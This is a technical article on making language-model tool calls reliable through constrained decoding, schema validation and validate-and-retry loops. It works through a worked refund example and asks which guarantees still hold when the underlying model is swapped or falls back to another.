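# Constrained decoding and validate-and-retry for language-model tool calls, and which guarantees hold when the model is replaced

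## How model text becomes a tool call

A large language model produces only text. To issue a refund or send an email, it writes a tool call, a structured request containing a tool name and arguments, and other software carries out the request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this division of labour as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs look like, the model determines when and how to request them, and the application's code runs them, except for a few tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers.

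A developer who connects a model to a payment system in this way has two worries. The text may be malformed, mistaken or against the rules, and the model that passed the tests may later be replaced. Engineers have several good ways to address the first worry, but it is harder to determine which of them still work after the model changes.

### One refund, step by step

For example, an online shop has a support assistant that can call `issue_refund(order_id, amount)`. Order 48213 contained a $40 lamp and a $12 mug. The lamp arrived broken, and the customer wants a refund for it. The model should call `issue_refund` with the arguments `{"order_id": "48213", "amount": 40}`, which are written in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields inside braces.

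The developer first writes a schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's arguments, their types and which of them are required. Here `order_id` is a string, `amount` is a number, and both are required. The model receives the schema as text. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message, the instructions at the start of a conversation, in a syntax it has trained the model on. The definitions take up space in the model's input and are billed like the rest of it. They do not, on their own, force the model to follow the schema.

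The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a unit of text that is often a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a piece of software called the decoder picks one and appends it. If *x* is everything the model has received so far, the probability of a whole call is the product of the steps:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i \mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

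Suppose the model has written `"amount": ` and now assigns a probability of 0.90 to `40`, 0.07 to `52`, 0.02 to a quotation mark and the rest to everything else. If the decoder picks the quotation mark, the amount becomes text and the payment code may crash. If it picks `52`, the call looks valid, but the shop pays for an unbroken mug. The same random draw can produce either error, and it doesn't distinguish errors of form from errors of judgement.

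The finished text goes to a parser, code that turns a string of characters into a data structure or reports that it cannot. OpenAI's interface separates the call from any surrounding prose and returns the tool's name and a JSON string of arguments, which the application decodes. A validator, code that checks a finished call and either accepts it or returns an error message, can then check the call against the tool's schema. In *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for refining tool calls, the server parses each call, routes it to the matching operation, and checks for missing or unknown fields, wrong types and out-of-bounds values. A language model can then optionally compare the arguments with the schema's written descriptions. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) checks only that the function exists, that the argument names match and include all the required ones, and that the values have the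 declared types.

The executor is the last step. It is the part of the application that looks up the tool's name and runs the corresponding function. The function contacts the payment service, and $40 leaves the shop's account. The application sends the outcome back to the model as text, and the model writes a reply to the customer or another call. A bad call caught before the executor runs it wastes only a little time, but once it has run, somebody has to get the money back.

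### Four levels of correctness

"Valid" can mean at least four things here, and much of the confusion about tool calls comes from mixing them up. Each row of the table shows the arguments of a refund call that fails at the level named.

| Level | Arguments of the failing call | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The call parses | `{"order_id": "48213", "amount": 40` | The closing brace is missing, so the parser returns an error |
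| It fits the schema | `{"order_id": "48213", "amount": "forty"}` | This is sound JSON, but the amount is text where the schema requires a number |
| It is the right call for the task | `{"order_id": "48213", "amount": 52}` | The shop refunds the mug as well as the lamp |
| It is permitted | `{"order_id": "48213", "amount": 40}` | The model sends the call before the customer has proved who they are |

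The call in the bottom row matches the one the shop wanted, character for character. The error is in the conversation history, so inspecting the call alone cannot reveal it. Rules that depend on more than the call itself are common in practice. One case in *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into code, is a retail rule that the assistant must authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. OpenAI tells developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to compare each proposed call with the approved scope before execution and to deny any call outside it. A permitted call can still be wrong, as when an authenticated customer receives a refund for the wrong item.

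A tool call can fit its schema and still contain wrong values, and even careful documentation can obscure this. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. Without enforcement, the model might supply `"two"` or `"2"`. With enforcement, Anthropic writes, the response always contains `2`. But a schema that asks for an integer guarantees only that the value is an integer, so `3` would also pass and the system would book one seat too many.

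*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports how requiring several models to follow a schema affected their format validity and accuracy on BFCL, a benchmark of function calls. Format validity is the share of calls in a valid format, and accuracy is the share whose parsed form matched the expected function and arguments. Llama and Mistral models already wrote valid calls every time, and the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, the schema raised format validity by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5, about what one would expect if some of the newly valid calls had previously been wrong only in format.

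The same tests scored abstention, the model's decision to call no tool when none fits. If the customer only asks when a refund will arrive, any `issue_refund` call is wrong, even if it is well formed. Abstention accuracy ranged from 0.460 to 0.915 across the models, a wider spread than for accuracy on the calls.

Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, which tested models on writing code that calls web services. Constraints derived from each service's specification eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments. Average correctness on the synthetic tasks rose by 209% or 143% in relative terms, depending on how much of the call the prompt already supplied. The unconstrained models had been wrong most of the time, often because they invented arguments, so constraints had far more errors to fix than with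 Llama or Mistral. The researchers scored correctness separately because a legal request can still go to the wrong address.

Application code can handle some of the third level instead of the model. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments the application already knows. In its refund example, the customer has already picked the order from a menu, so the tool should take no order number and the code should supply it. The model then cannot name the wrong order, but it can still refund the wrong amount, if it sets the amount, or call the tool when it should not.

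All of this assumes that the schema describes the tool accurately. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) counts tool schemas as part of the trusted base, the components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For example, the shop's schema might describe `amount` in dollars while a new release of the payment service reads it in cents. If the model writes 40, the call passes at every level in the table, but the customer receives 40 cents instead of $40.

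### Guarantees and rates

A guarantee, as the word is used from here on, is a property that holds for every output the model could produce. A rate is the share of outputs that had the property when somebody tested one particular model. Write *P<sub>M</sub>(y | x)* for the probability that model *M* produces output *y* on input *x*, and let *φ(y)* equal 1 if *y* has the property (fitting the schema, say) and 0 if not. Then the rate and the guarantee are

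$$r_M=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y}P_M(y\mid x)\,\varphi(y)\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varphi(y)=1\ \text{ for every } y \text{ that can reach the executor.}$$

The rate depends on the model, so replacing *M* may raise or lower it, and it has to be measured again. The guarantee depends instead on the code that decides what can reach the executor. It holds even for an untested model, provided that code is still in place and still works with the new model.

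*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) reports the effects of training and constrained decoding on OpenAI's own benchmark of complicated schemas. The 2023 model gpt-4-0613 scored below 40%, while an August 2024 model trained to follow schemas scored 93%. OpenAI judged that too low for robust applications and added constrained decoding, which raised the score to 100%. The judgement seems fair, because at 93% per call, and if failures are independent, a task of ten calls would avoid malformed calls only about 48% of the time. OpenAI also offered constrained decoding for tool calls on every model with tool support back to gpt-4-0613, so the same guarantee that calls match the schema covered models whose scores without it differed by more than 50 percentage points.

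The 100% score does not by itself guarantee a valid call. The Llama and Mistral models above also scored 100% for format with no enforcement, and nothing prevents them from producing a broken call on the next request. OpenAI's guarantee comes from constrained decoding. According to OpenAI, it does not hold if the model refuses the request or if the output hits a length limit before it is complete, and in the 2024 release it did not cover several calls made in parallel.

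A guarantee can also cover only properties that someone has stated precisely enough for code to enforce. Stating them that precisely is easy for JSON, fairly easy for a schema, and possible for many permission rules. It usually isn't possible for "the right refund for this customer", because a shop that could write down that rule for every conversation would have little need for a model to apply it. At the third level, developers therefore mostly have success rates rather than guarantees.

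### The ways a model gets replaced

A model swap is the replacement of the language model while the surrounding software stays the same. The simplest example is a version upgrade, which can happen without any action by the developer. In *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that applications using the general name gpt-4 would move to a new version automatically. Developers could pin the old version by using its dated name. OpenAI promised not to alter pinned models, and acknowledged that a new release may do worse on some tasks. It committed to keeping the old versions available until at least June 2024, but did not promise to keep them permanently.

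A team may also move to another vendor. If the old vendor enforced the schema on its own servers, the team loses that enforcement too, and the new vendor's equivalent may accept different schemas. OpenAI's strict mode requires a schema to list every field as required and uses a null value for optional ones, while Anthropic's examples of strict tools leave optional fields off the required list. If `issue_refund` had an optional `reason` field, OpenAI's strict mode would reject the Anthropic version of its schema. A team may instead switch to a different size of model, usually a smaller and cheaper one from the same family. The interface often stays identical, but as with a change of vendor, a rate measured on the old model may not hold for the new one.

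The least visible form of replacement is automatic fallback, in which a second model takes over during a session. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an opt-in version for developers. When a safety classifier declines a request, the service runs it on another model, and later turns can go straight to that model for about an hour. If the first model wrote a call to one of the application's own tools before the handover, the developer must drop that call from the history on the next turn. In Anthropic's consumer product, such switching is on by default for its Fable models, and Anthropic notes that the checks cover files, search results and other material the user never typed. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which monitors rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, also has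 a setting that changes models when the preferred one is overloaded, according to Classmethod's *I investigated the fallback model settings (fallbackModel) in Claude Code*.

For the shop, this could mean that one model authenticates the customer and looks up the order, a classifier mistakes a pasted error log for an attack, and a different model, which nobody at the shop has tried on refunds, decides the amount. The response includes the name of the model that answered, in both Anthropic's interface and OpenAI's request logs, so an application can detect the change if its developers check for it. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, lists a change of model among the things that can disrupt behaviour a team had already accepted. It also reports much less evidence from sustained operation, where most swaps happen, than from controlled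 evaluations.

### From prompted JSON to enforced schemas

At first, developers asked for JSON in the prompt, parsed the reply and repeated the request if parsing failed. In June 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, with models fine-tuned to recognise when a request needed a function and to answer with matching JSON. Later that year it added a JSON mode, which aimed to produce well-formed JSON but did not guarantee that the output would match a schema. Willison (2024) recalled in his weblog post *OpenAI* that both features usually worked but neither came with a guarantee, while people running open-weight models, which anyone can download, could already get one from tools such as jsonformer and the grammars in llama.cpp. OpenAI added schema enforcement to its hosted models in August 2024. Anthropic followed with a public beta in November 2025, and its *Structured outputs* presents the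 feature as a remedy for parsing errors, missing fields and the retries they cause.

Developers can intervene at three points between the model's token probabilities and the tool's execution. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero while the model is writing the call. Validate-and-retry checks the finished call and returns any error to the model for another attempt, until a call passes or the process reaches a limit. A gate is deterministic code between the model and the tools that allows or refuses each call under a written policy.

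## Constraining the decoder so that malformed calls cannot be written

In the refund example, the model gave a 2% probability to opening the amount with a quotation mark. If a shop issues 10,000 refunds a day, about 200 would fail because of that token. Better prompting or more training might lower the probability but can't bring it to zero. Constrained decoding can, because it removes the token from the choices before the decoder picks one.

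Constrained decoding makes malformed calls impossible instead of rare, without changing the model's weights or requiring a second request to repair the format. The constraints also come from a document that developers already keep. Maninger and colleagues wrote a program that automatically turns OpenAPI specifications, the standard machine-readable descriptions of web services, into constraints. Some of the specifications in their tests were more than 76,000 lines long. They left fine-tuning out of their comparison partly because its gains can be lost when a specification changes, whereas constraints can be updated by running the program again.

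### From schema to mask

Before the model writes anything, a decoding engine compiles the schema into an automaton, which is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a character. A text is valid if its characters trace a path from the start state to an accepting state. A finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states, is enough for `issue_refund`. Its arrows spell out `{"order_id": "`, loop over the characters of the order number, spell out `", "amount": `, loop over the digits of the amount, allow a decimal point followed by more digits, and finish with a closing brace.

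A finite automaton cannot match arbitrarily deep nested brackets, because each level would need new states. Grammars that allow such nesting, including JSON in general, need a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack. The engine pushes an entry onto the stack when it enters a list or an object and pops it at the matching bracket, so the stack records which lists and objects are still open.

While the model writes, the engine and the decoder repeat four operations for every token.

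1. The engine works out which tokens are legal. If *L* is the set of all texts that fit the schema and *w* is the text so far, a token *t* is legal when some further text *u* would complete the call:

$$V_w=\{\,t : wtu\in L \text{ for some text } u\,\}$$

2. The decoder gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

$$\tilde P(t\mid x,w)=\frac{P(t\mid x,w)}{\sum_{t'\in V_w}P(t'\mid x,w)}\quad\text{for } t\in V_w$$

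3. The decoder samples a token from the rescaled distribution.
4. The engine follows the arrows for that token's characters to a new state.

The marker that ends the call is legal only when *w* is a complete member of *L*. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in practice, the software sets the raw scores of illegal tokens to minus infinity before it converts scores to probabilities, so their probability is zero.

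The guarantee follows by induction. If the schema allows at least one call, the empty text can be extended into a valid call. Each legal token preserves that property, and the call can end only when it is complete. The argument doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so it applies to any model, however often it would write bad JSON without the constraint.

### Three steps of the refund call

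The table shows three of the steps in the shop's call. The probabilities are invented, and those in the middle row come from the earlier example. The schema requires both fields and forbids any others.

| Text so far ends in | Model's probabilities | After masking and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| `"order_id": "48213` | `",` 0.80; `"}` 0.12; `"` 0.05; `7` 0.03 | `",` 0.909; `"` 0.057; `7` 0.034 |
| `"amount": ` | `40` 0.90; `52` 0.07; `"` 0.02; others 0.01 | `40` 0.928; `52` 0.072 |
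| `"amount": 40` | `}` 0.85; `,` 0.10; `.` 0.05 | `}` 0.944; `.` 0.056 |

In the top row, the likeliest token is a quotation mark joined to a comma. These belong to different parts of the grammar: the quotation mark closes the order number, and the comma separates the fields of the object. Language-model vocabularies contain many such tokens because they are built from common character sequences without regard to JSON. The engine therefore has to run each candidate token through the automaton character by character. The token that joins a quotation mark to a comma passes. The one that joins a quotation mark to a closing brace fails at the brace, because the object would close without an amount. The digit 7 is also legal, although it would change the order number to another customer's.

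When the model writes the amount, the mask removes the quotation mark, which raises the chance of also refunding the mug from 7% to 7.2%. Masking does not prevent mistakes that fit the schema, because it redistributes the probability of the malformed options among all the legal tokens, correct and mistaken, without changing the ratio between any two of them.

After `40`, the mask blocks the comma, which would begin a third field. Once the model writes the brace, the only legal token is the end of the call.

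The walk-through assumes that the fields come in the order the schema lists them. *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)*, a manual page for Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving models, describes a setting that lets the arguments come in any order. NVIDIA warns that this setting weakens the checks for missing and duplicate fields, probably because exact checks would make the automaton too large. It would have to record which fields had already appeared, and *n* fields have 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible combinations.

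### ToolDec and the first tool-call automata

Researchers applied this method to tool calls within months of OpenAI introducing function calling. *Don't Fine-Tune, Decode* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented ToolDec, which builds a finite automaton from a tool's documentation. Each parameter gets two small automata, one that accepts only the parameter's name and one that accepts values of its type. Every path through the call includes the automata for required parameters, while extra transitions allow optional parameters to be skipped. The method covered more than 16,000 tools.

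ToolDec also constrains the choice of tool. It arranges the tokens of all the tool names in a prefix tree, where names that begin with the same tokens share a branch, so the model cannot name a tool that does not exist. Each leaf leads to the automaton for that tool's arguments. *ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of tree for nearly 47,000 tools, but it applies the mask only while the model selects the tool and leaves the arguments unconstrained.

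ToolDec is based on the argument that general-purpose models already know roughly which tool to use and fail mostly on syntax. The results partly support this. Mistral-Instruct-7B, a small open model, made syntax errors on over 90% of tasks with some unfamiliar tools and scored 0% on the benchmark. With ToolDec, its accuracy rose to 52%, about the same as ToolLLM, a model fine-tuned on data in the benchmark's format. ToolLLM still made syntax errors on more than 20% of tasks. ToolDec eliminated every syntax error, but Mistral-Instruct still failed about half the time, so the remaining failures had other causes.

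Zhang and colleagues noted that the method works with any model whose token scores are accessible, as they were for the open models they tested. A developer who rents a model from a vendor usually receives only the finished text, and so has to rely on the vendor to apply the masks.

### Computing masks fast enough

Modern vocabularies are large, with about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta. A naive engine would test every token against the grammar at every step. Dong and colleagues found that computing the masks this way with a pushdown automaton took 66 milliseconds per token, roughly ten times as long as the model needs to generate one (about 6 milliseconds).

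With a finite automaton, the engine can compute the mask for each state once, in advance. Outlines, an open-source library that Brandon Willard and Rémi Louf described in 2023, made this approach popular. A pushdown automaton does not directly allow this precomputation, because its stack can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many possible stacks.

XGrammar avoids this by splitting the vocabulary into two groups. For most tokens, legality depends only on the top of the stack, so the engine computes it ahead of time. Inside a string, for instance, a token made of ordinary letters is legal however deeply the string is nested. The remaining tokens run past the end of the current grammar rule, so their legality also depends on what lies further down the stack. The token that closes the order number and adds a comma is one of them. With Llama 3.1 and the JSON grammar, only 1,134 of the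 128,000 tokens fell into this second group. The engine ruled out most of these in advance by looking at what could follow each rule in the grammar, which left 120 to check while the model was running.

Together with some simplification of the automaton, this cut the time per mask from 66 milliseconds to 0.018. The engine also computes masks on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, so much of the remaining mask time doesn't delay the output. In a complete serving system, constrained decoding raised the time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds for a single request, and from 9.0 to 9.2 for sixteen at once. It also made 100% of Llama 3.1 8B's function calls syntactically correct, up from 62%. Without the constraint, the model often added explanations around the call or gave a field the wrong type.

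Engines differ in accuracy as well as speed. Dong and colleagues, who were describing a competitor, report that Outlines looks only at the most recent grammar symbol when it handles more complex grammars, and can therefore misjudge tokens that span several symbols. Outlines may have changed since. In any engine, wrongly allowing a token breaks the guarantee, while wrongly forbidding one forces the model to write the same call with an unusual sequence of tokens. Each mask lists tokens from one model's vocabulary, so a model with a different vocabulary needs new masks.

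### Grammars that switch on at a tool call

In a single turn, a support assistant may reason about the lamp, call a tool, and apologise both before and after the call. A grammar that required JSON from the first token would prevent the assistant from writing the apologies, but the call would be unconstrained if the grammar allowed free text everywhere.

*XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a construct named TagDispatch. The developer registers a tag for each tool and attaches a grammar to it. The tag is the short string that opens a call to that tool in the model's own format. At first the model writes freely while a string-matching automaton checks the output for all the tags at once. When the text matches the tag for `issue_refund`, the engine switches to that tool's argument grammar and starts masking tokens. When the call is complete, the engine stops masking,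 and the model can write prose or open another call.

The harder problem was that the set of tools can change with each request, so an engine that stores compiled grammars whole has to start again each time. Li and colleagues drew tools at random from a pool of 1,908 for each of 100 requests. No complete grammar recurred, but 80% of the smaller pieces had already appeared when each request offered 100 tools, and 96% had when each offered 500. XGrammar-2 stores and reuses these pieces, and it computes most masks only when the model first reaches the state that needs them. Compilation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than a second for the original XGrammar, and complete responses took at most 6% longer than unconstrained ones. The end-to-end tests used small models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

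This speed makes it practical for the shop to build a new schema for each conversation, in which `order_id` accepts only the logged-in customer's order numbers. The decoder would then be unable to write another customer's order number, but it could still pick the wrong order from the logged-in customer's list.

Switching the grammar on at a tag also limits the guarantee to calls the model opens correctly. Li and colleagues report that 100% of arguments fit the schema whenever the model produces a tool call. If the model misspells the tag or describes the refund in prose instead, the engine treats the output as ordinary text. No malformed call reaches the payment service, but the customer doesn't get the $40 refund. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model in their accuracy test, made the correct call only 33% of the time, even when every schema check passed.

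### The guarantee and its exceptions

For any model and any input, constrained decoding guarantees that a call's arguments fit the schema if three conditions hold, each of which can fail: the engine is running, it has compiled the whole schema correctly, and the model reaches the end of the call.

Truncation is the simplest failure. A mask can block illegal tokens, but it cannot make the model finish before it reaches the output length limit, whichever vendor runs the mask. A call cut off at `{"order_id": "48213", "amount": 4` contains only legal tokens but is invalid because it is incomplete. Worse, a parser that added the missing brace would cause a $4 refund. The application should therefore check why the response ended before it uses the arguments.

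Refusals fall outside the refund schema by design, because a model has to be able to decline a request in words. OpenAI lists software's ability to detect these refusals as a benefit of Structured Outputs, its schema-enforcement feature, and OpenAI's programming libraries parse them separately from normal answers. OpenAI also tells developers that there is "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses". That seems right about the format of complete responses that are not refusals, but it does not cover a correctly formatted call that refunds the wrong amount.

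The easiest condition to miss is probably that the engine must be running and must have compiled the whole schema. Dynamo's structural tags, which are grammars of the kind just described, are on by default, but NVIDIA documents several situations in which some or all of the enforcement disappears.

| Situation | What Dynamo does |
|---|---|
| The software that parses this model's tool calls has no structural tag | Serves the request with best-effort tool calling |
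| TensorRT-LLM, one of the engines that can run the model, has its default settings | Serves the request and ignores the tags |
| The developer has marked a tool as not strict | Relaxes the schema for that tool's arguments |
| The tag builder cannot safely represent part of a schema | Keeps the outer format of the call and relaxes that part |
| A schema contains a text pattern that the grammar engine does not support | May reject the request |

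Only a rejected request produces an error that a developer is sure to notice. In the other cases the response arrives as usual, and a good model will probably have written a valid call anyway. A team could go for months believing that valid calls are guaranteed when the model is only producing them most of the time.

When a developer marks a tool as strict, Dynamo rejects its schema if it uses any of several JSON Schema logical operators, such as those for "exactly one of these" and "not this". It also rejects schemas that nest objects more than ten levels below the root or list more than 1,000 permitted values, so a shop with 1,500 products could not list them all as legal values for a field. Upper and lower bounds on numbers can pass this check, but NVIDIA says that passing does not guarantee that the engine enforces every constraint. A shop whose schema caps refunds at $500 should therefore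 test whether the decoder can still write a larger amount.

### The distortion objection

A more fundamental complaint is that masking changes which valid call the model makes. Suppose the model is about to choose a tool and gives `issue_refund` a probability of 60% and `look_up_order` 40%. Suppose also that, without masking, only 10% of its refund calls would fit the schema, compared with 90% of its look-ups.

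Both names are legal, so the mask leaves the choice at 60/40. If the model picks the refund, later masks steer it to one of the few valid ways of finishing. Now consider a different procedure, in which the model writes whole calls freely and the application throws away the malformed ones. Valid refunds make up 0.60 × 0.10 = 6% of everything the model writes, and valid look-ups make up 0.40 × 0.90 = 36%. Among the calls that survive, the refund's share is

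$$\frac{0.06}{0.06+0.36}\approx 14\%$$

and the look-up's share is about 86%. The same model under the same schema would usually issue a refund under one procedure and usually look up the order under the other.

The general formula shows where the difference comes from. Let *Z<sub>i</sub>* be the share of probability that the mask leaves standing at step *i*. For a valid call *y*,

$$P_{\text{mask}}(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{\prod_i Z_i}\qquad\text{while}\qquad P(y\mid x,\text{valid})=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(\text{valid}\mid x)}$$

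Discarding malformed calls multiplies the probability of every valid call by the same factor. Masking multiplies each call's probability by a different factor, which is largest where the mask removed the most. In the example, the probability of refunds as a group is multiplied by 10, and that of look-ups by about 1.1. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), who build constrained decoders, accept in *AGDECODE* that strict enforcement inherently distorts the model's distribution and may make its output less coherent. NVIDIA describes a similar effect in practice, where answers may contain awkward phrasing or fragments that look like tool calls if the prompt still lists the tools but the mask forbids opening a call.

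If the unconstrained model would write a malformed call with probability *ε* on a given prompt, the two procedures can differ by at most *ε* in the probability they give to any tool. Both give each valid call at least the probability that the unconstrained model gave it. Those probabilities already add up to 1 − *ε*, so the procedures can differ only in how they distribute the remaining *ε*. In the example, *ε* is 58%, so the 46-point gap is within the bound. For a model that writes malformed calls one time in a thousand, the gap is at most a tenth of a percentage point. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the weak models that most need constraints, and much less to the Llama and Mistral models that followed the format every time in the benchmark described earlier.

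Whether 14/86 is the better answer also depends on why the refund calls were malformed. If the model kept writing the amount as `"$40"`, its decision to issue a refund was sound and only the formatting was wrong. Masking fixes the formatting and keeps the decision, while discarding malformed calls would make a refund less likely because of a formatting habit. But if the customer never gave an order number and the model kept leaving the field out, the failures were evidence against calling that tool at all. The mask would force the model to supply a string for the missing number, and the model would probably invent one. The probabilities do not show which case applies. A later section covers experiments on how often constraints make tool choice better or worse in practice.

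### Correcting the distribution

For a developer who does want the 14/86 split, the exact correction is easy to write down. At each step, the decoder should multiply a token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from that point, would end up with a valid call:

$$P(t\mid x,w,\text{valid})\ \propto\ P(t\mid x,w)\cdot c(wt)$$

For the two tools, *c* is 0.10 and 0.90. Plain masking amounts to setting *c* to 1 wherever it is above zero. The true value of *c* depends on every possible continuation, and there are far too many to add up.

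In 2024, Kanghee Park and colleagues proposed a way to learn *c*, called grammar-aligned decoding. Their algorithm starts with *c* equal to 1 everywhere, which is ordinary masking. After each sample, it lowers the estimates along that sample's path by the probability the masks removed there. Suppose the first sample is a refund and the mask removes 90% of the probability after the tool's name. For the next sample, the refund has a weight of 0.06 and the look-up 0.40, a split of about 13/87. Once a sample has also gone through the look-up, the look-up's weight falls to 0.36 and the split settles at 14/86. A real grammar has many branches, so this takes many samples. The method suits someone who draws a thousand outputs from one prompt. The shop's assistant usually writes one call per prompt, so it gets only the first sample, which comes from the uncorrected distribution.

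João Loula and colleagues used a different approach in 2025, sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method that develops many partial answers side by side. If the system starts 100 copies of the call, 60 might choose the refund and 40 the look-up. Each copy continues under the mask and carries a weight, which the system multiplies at every step by the share of probability the mask allowed. If that share is 10% in total for each refund copy and 90% for each look-up, the refund copies end with a total weight of 60 × 0.10 = 6 and the look-ups with 40 × 0.90 = 36. Picking one copy in proportion to its weight then gives a refund 14% of the time and a look-up 86% of the time. Along the way, the system drops copies with low weights and duplicates those with high ones to focus computation on the more promising ones. The correction works on a single request, but the model has to write several calls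 to deliver one, and the result is approximate with only a handful of copies. The weights can include checks on meaning as well as grammar.

Also in 2025, Kareem Ahmed, Kai-Wei Chang and Guy Van den Broeck published a method called locally constrained resampling. The model first writes a whole answer. The method then builds a simpler distribution around that answer, in which the constraint is easy to impose exactly, draws valid candidates from it, and reweights them towards the model's own distribution. It too uses extra computation to improve accuracy.

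All these corrections are meant to restore the model's own distribution over valid calls. They help when the model's probabilities favour the right call and the masks distort them. If the model gave a high probability to refunding the mug, the corrected decoder will too.

### How much meaning the decoder can enforce

A schema can already enforce some semantic constraints, as the list of the customer's own orders shows. In principle, the decoder could enforce more. A token is legal if at least one valid completion can follow it, and "valid" could mean more than grammatical. The engine would need a way to check, at every token, whether such a completion exists.

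AGDecode is a recent attempt to do this for programs in C, where small errors can crash a machine. It blocks three of them: using a pointer that may be null, dividing by a number that may be zero, and reading a variable that has no value yet. A grammar alone cannot rule these out, because whether `16 / num` is safe, for example, depends on what the earlier lines establish about `num`.

The system represents the unfinished program as a tree with holes where the model has yet to write. It attaches rules to each part of the tree, such as the rule that the right-hand side of a division must not be zero, and translates the tree and the rules into logical formulas. It then uses Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to check whether any way of filling the holes gives a safe program. If Z3 proves that none does, the decoder rejects the token. In one test, the model had written a line that checks an array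 pointer before a loop reads from the array. When the researchers deleted that line, the system blocked the bracket that would have begun the read.

Maghera and colleagues prove that the method makes no mistakes if the prover always gives an answer, but a real prover sometimes runs out of time. The developer can then reject every undecided token, which keeps the guarantee but blocks some correct programs, or accept undecided tokens in the hope that a later check will resolve them. The researchers accepted them in their evaluation, in which the 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama wrote solutions to 77 programming tasks at three levels of randomness.

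| | Share of checks | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Prover found the token unsafe | 39–46% | 0.001–0.002 seconds |
| Prover found a safe completion | 31–39% | 1.1–2.0 seconds |
| Prover reached the time limit, token accepted | 22–25% | 5 seconds |

The ranges cover the three levels of randomness, so between a fifth and a quarter of the checks let a token through unverified. Each check covers all the text so far, so a program that passes the final check is as safe as if every check had succeeded. But when a later check failed, the system could not go back and find the token at fault. And once the model had written the asterisk that reads through a pointer, it could rarely continue safely, because the missing safety check belonged on an earlier line.

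The delay is the larger obstacle to using such a system for tool calls. XGrammar computes a mask for JSON in less than 40 microseconds, so a successful AGDecode check takes tens of thousands of times as long. Maghera and colleagues conclude that checking every token is mostly infeasible, and suggest checking at the ends of statements instead, where fewer possibilities remain and the prover tends to finish quickly.

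A refund call is much simpler than a C program, and checking a rule such as "the amount must not exceed the price of the damaged item" takes a database query rather than a theorem prover. But checking the rule during decoding still takes more work than checking it afterwards. A 20-token call would require at least 20 checks inside the decoder, most of them on fragments like `"amount": 4`, which could still become 4, 40 or 400. Once the call is complete, the application needs only one check.

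## Checking the call afterwards and asking again

Suppose the model swaps two digits and requests a refund on order 48231 instead of 48213. The call parses and fits the schema, since `order_id` can be any string. But one query to the shop's database shows that this customer has no order 48231, so the application can report that to the model and ask for another call.

This method, validate-and-retry, is appealing largely because it requires little from the model. The loop works on finished text, so it needs no token probabilities and runs just as well on a model rented through an API. It doesn't mask tokens, so the model can reason in free text before it writes the call. The validator is ordinary code with access to the order database, the payment history and the clock, so it can check facts that no grammar could encode, such as whether the shop refunded the lamp five minutes ago.

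Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, argues that a team that has to run on several vendors' models keeps the schema in the prompt and validates the reply afterwards, because vendors differ in how strictly they enforce a schema. The validate-and-retry loop stays useful even where a vendor constrains the decoder, because JSON Schema cannot express some checks, such as a rule that two fields must agree or that a value must appear in a list elsewhere in the same answer.

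### One refund through the loop

For each request, the application does the following.

1. It parses the model's text.
2. It checks the call against the schema.
3. It checks the values against live data: whether the order exists and belongs to this customer, and whether the amount matches an open claim.
4. If everything passes, it executes the call and the loop ends.
5. If something fails, it adds the rejected call and a specific error message to the conversation and asks the model again.
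6. After a fixed number of failures it stops asking, and either refuses the request or switches to a deterministic fallback.

The refund might go like this:

| Attempt | Arguments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `{"order_id": "48231", "amount": 40}` | Error: this customer has no order 48231. Recent orders: 48213 (lamp, mug), 47790 (kettle). |
| 2 | `{"order_id": "48213", "amount": 52}` | Error: the open damage claim on order 48213 covers the lamp only, $40. |
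| 3 | `{"order_id": "48213", "amount": 40}` | All checks pass, and the application issues the refund. |

The validator can reject the second attempt only because the shop keeps a record of damage claims. Without that record, 52 would pass every check, since the order did cost $52.

Typed-output libraries such as Instructor package this loop for Python programmers. The developer defines the answer as a class in Pydantic, a data-validation library, giving each field a type and limits and, where necessary, adding functions that compare fields. Verma's own loop, also built on Pydantic, puts the schema in the system prompt, validates the reply, and on failure appends both the reply and Pydantic's error text before asking again, up to three more times. By default, Pydantic converts types where possible, so an amount of `"40"` would pass as the number 40 without a retry. It also ignores unknown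 fields, so if the model added `"currency": "EUR"`, the shop would pay 40 dollars and nobody would see an error.

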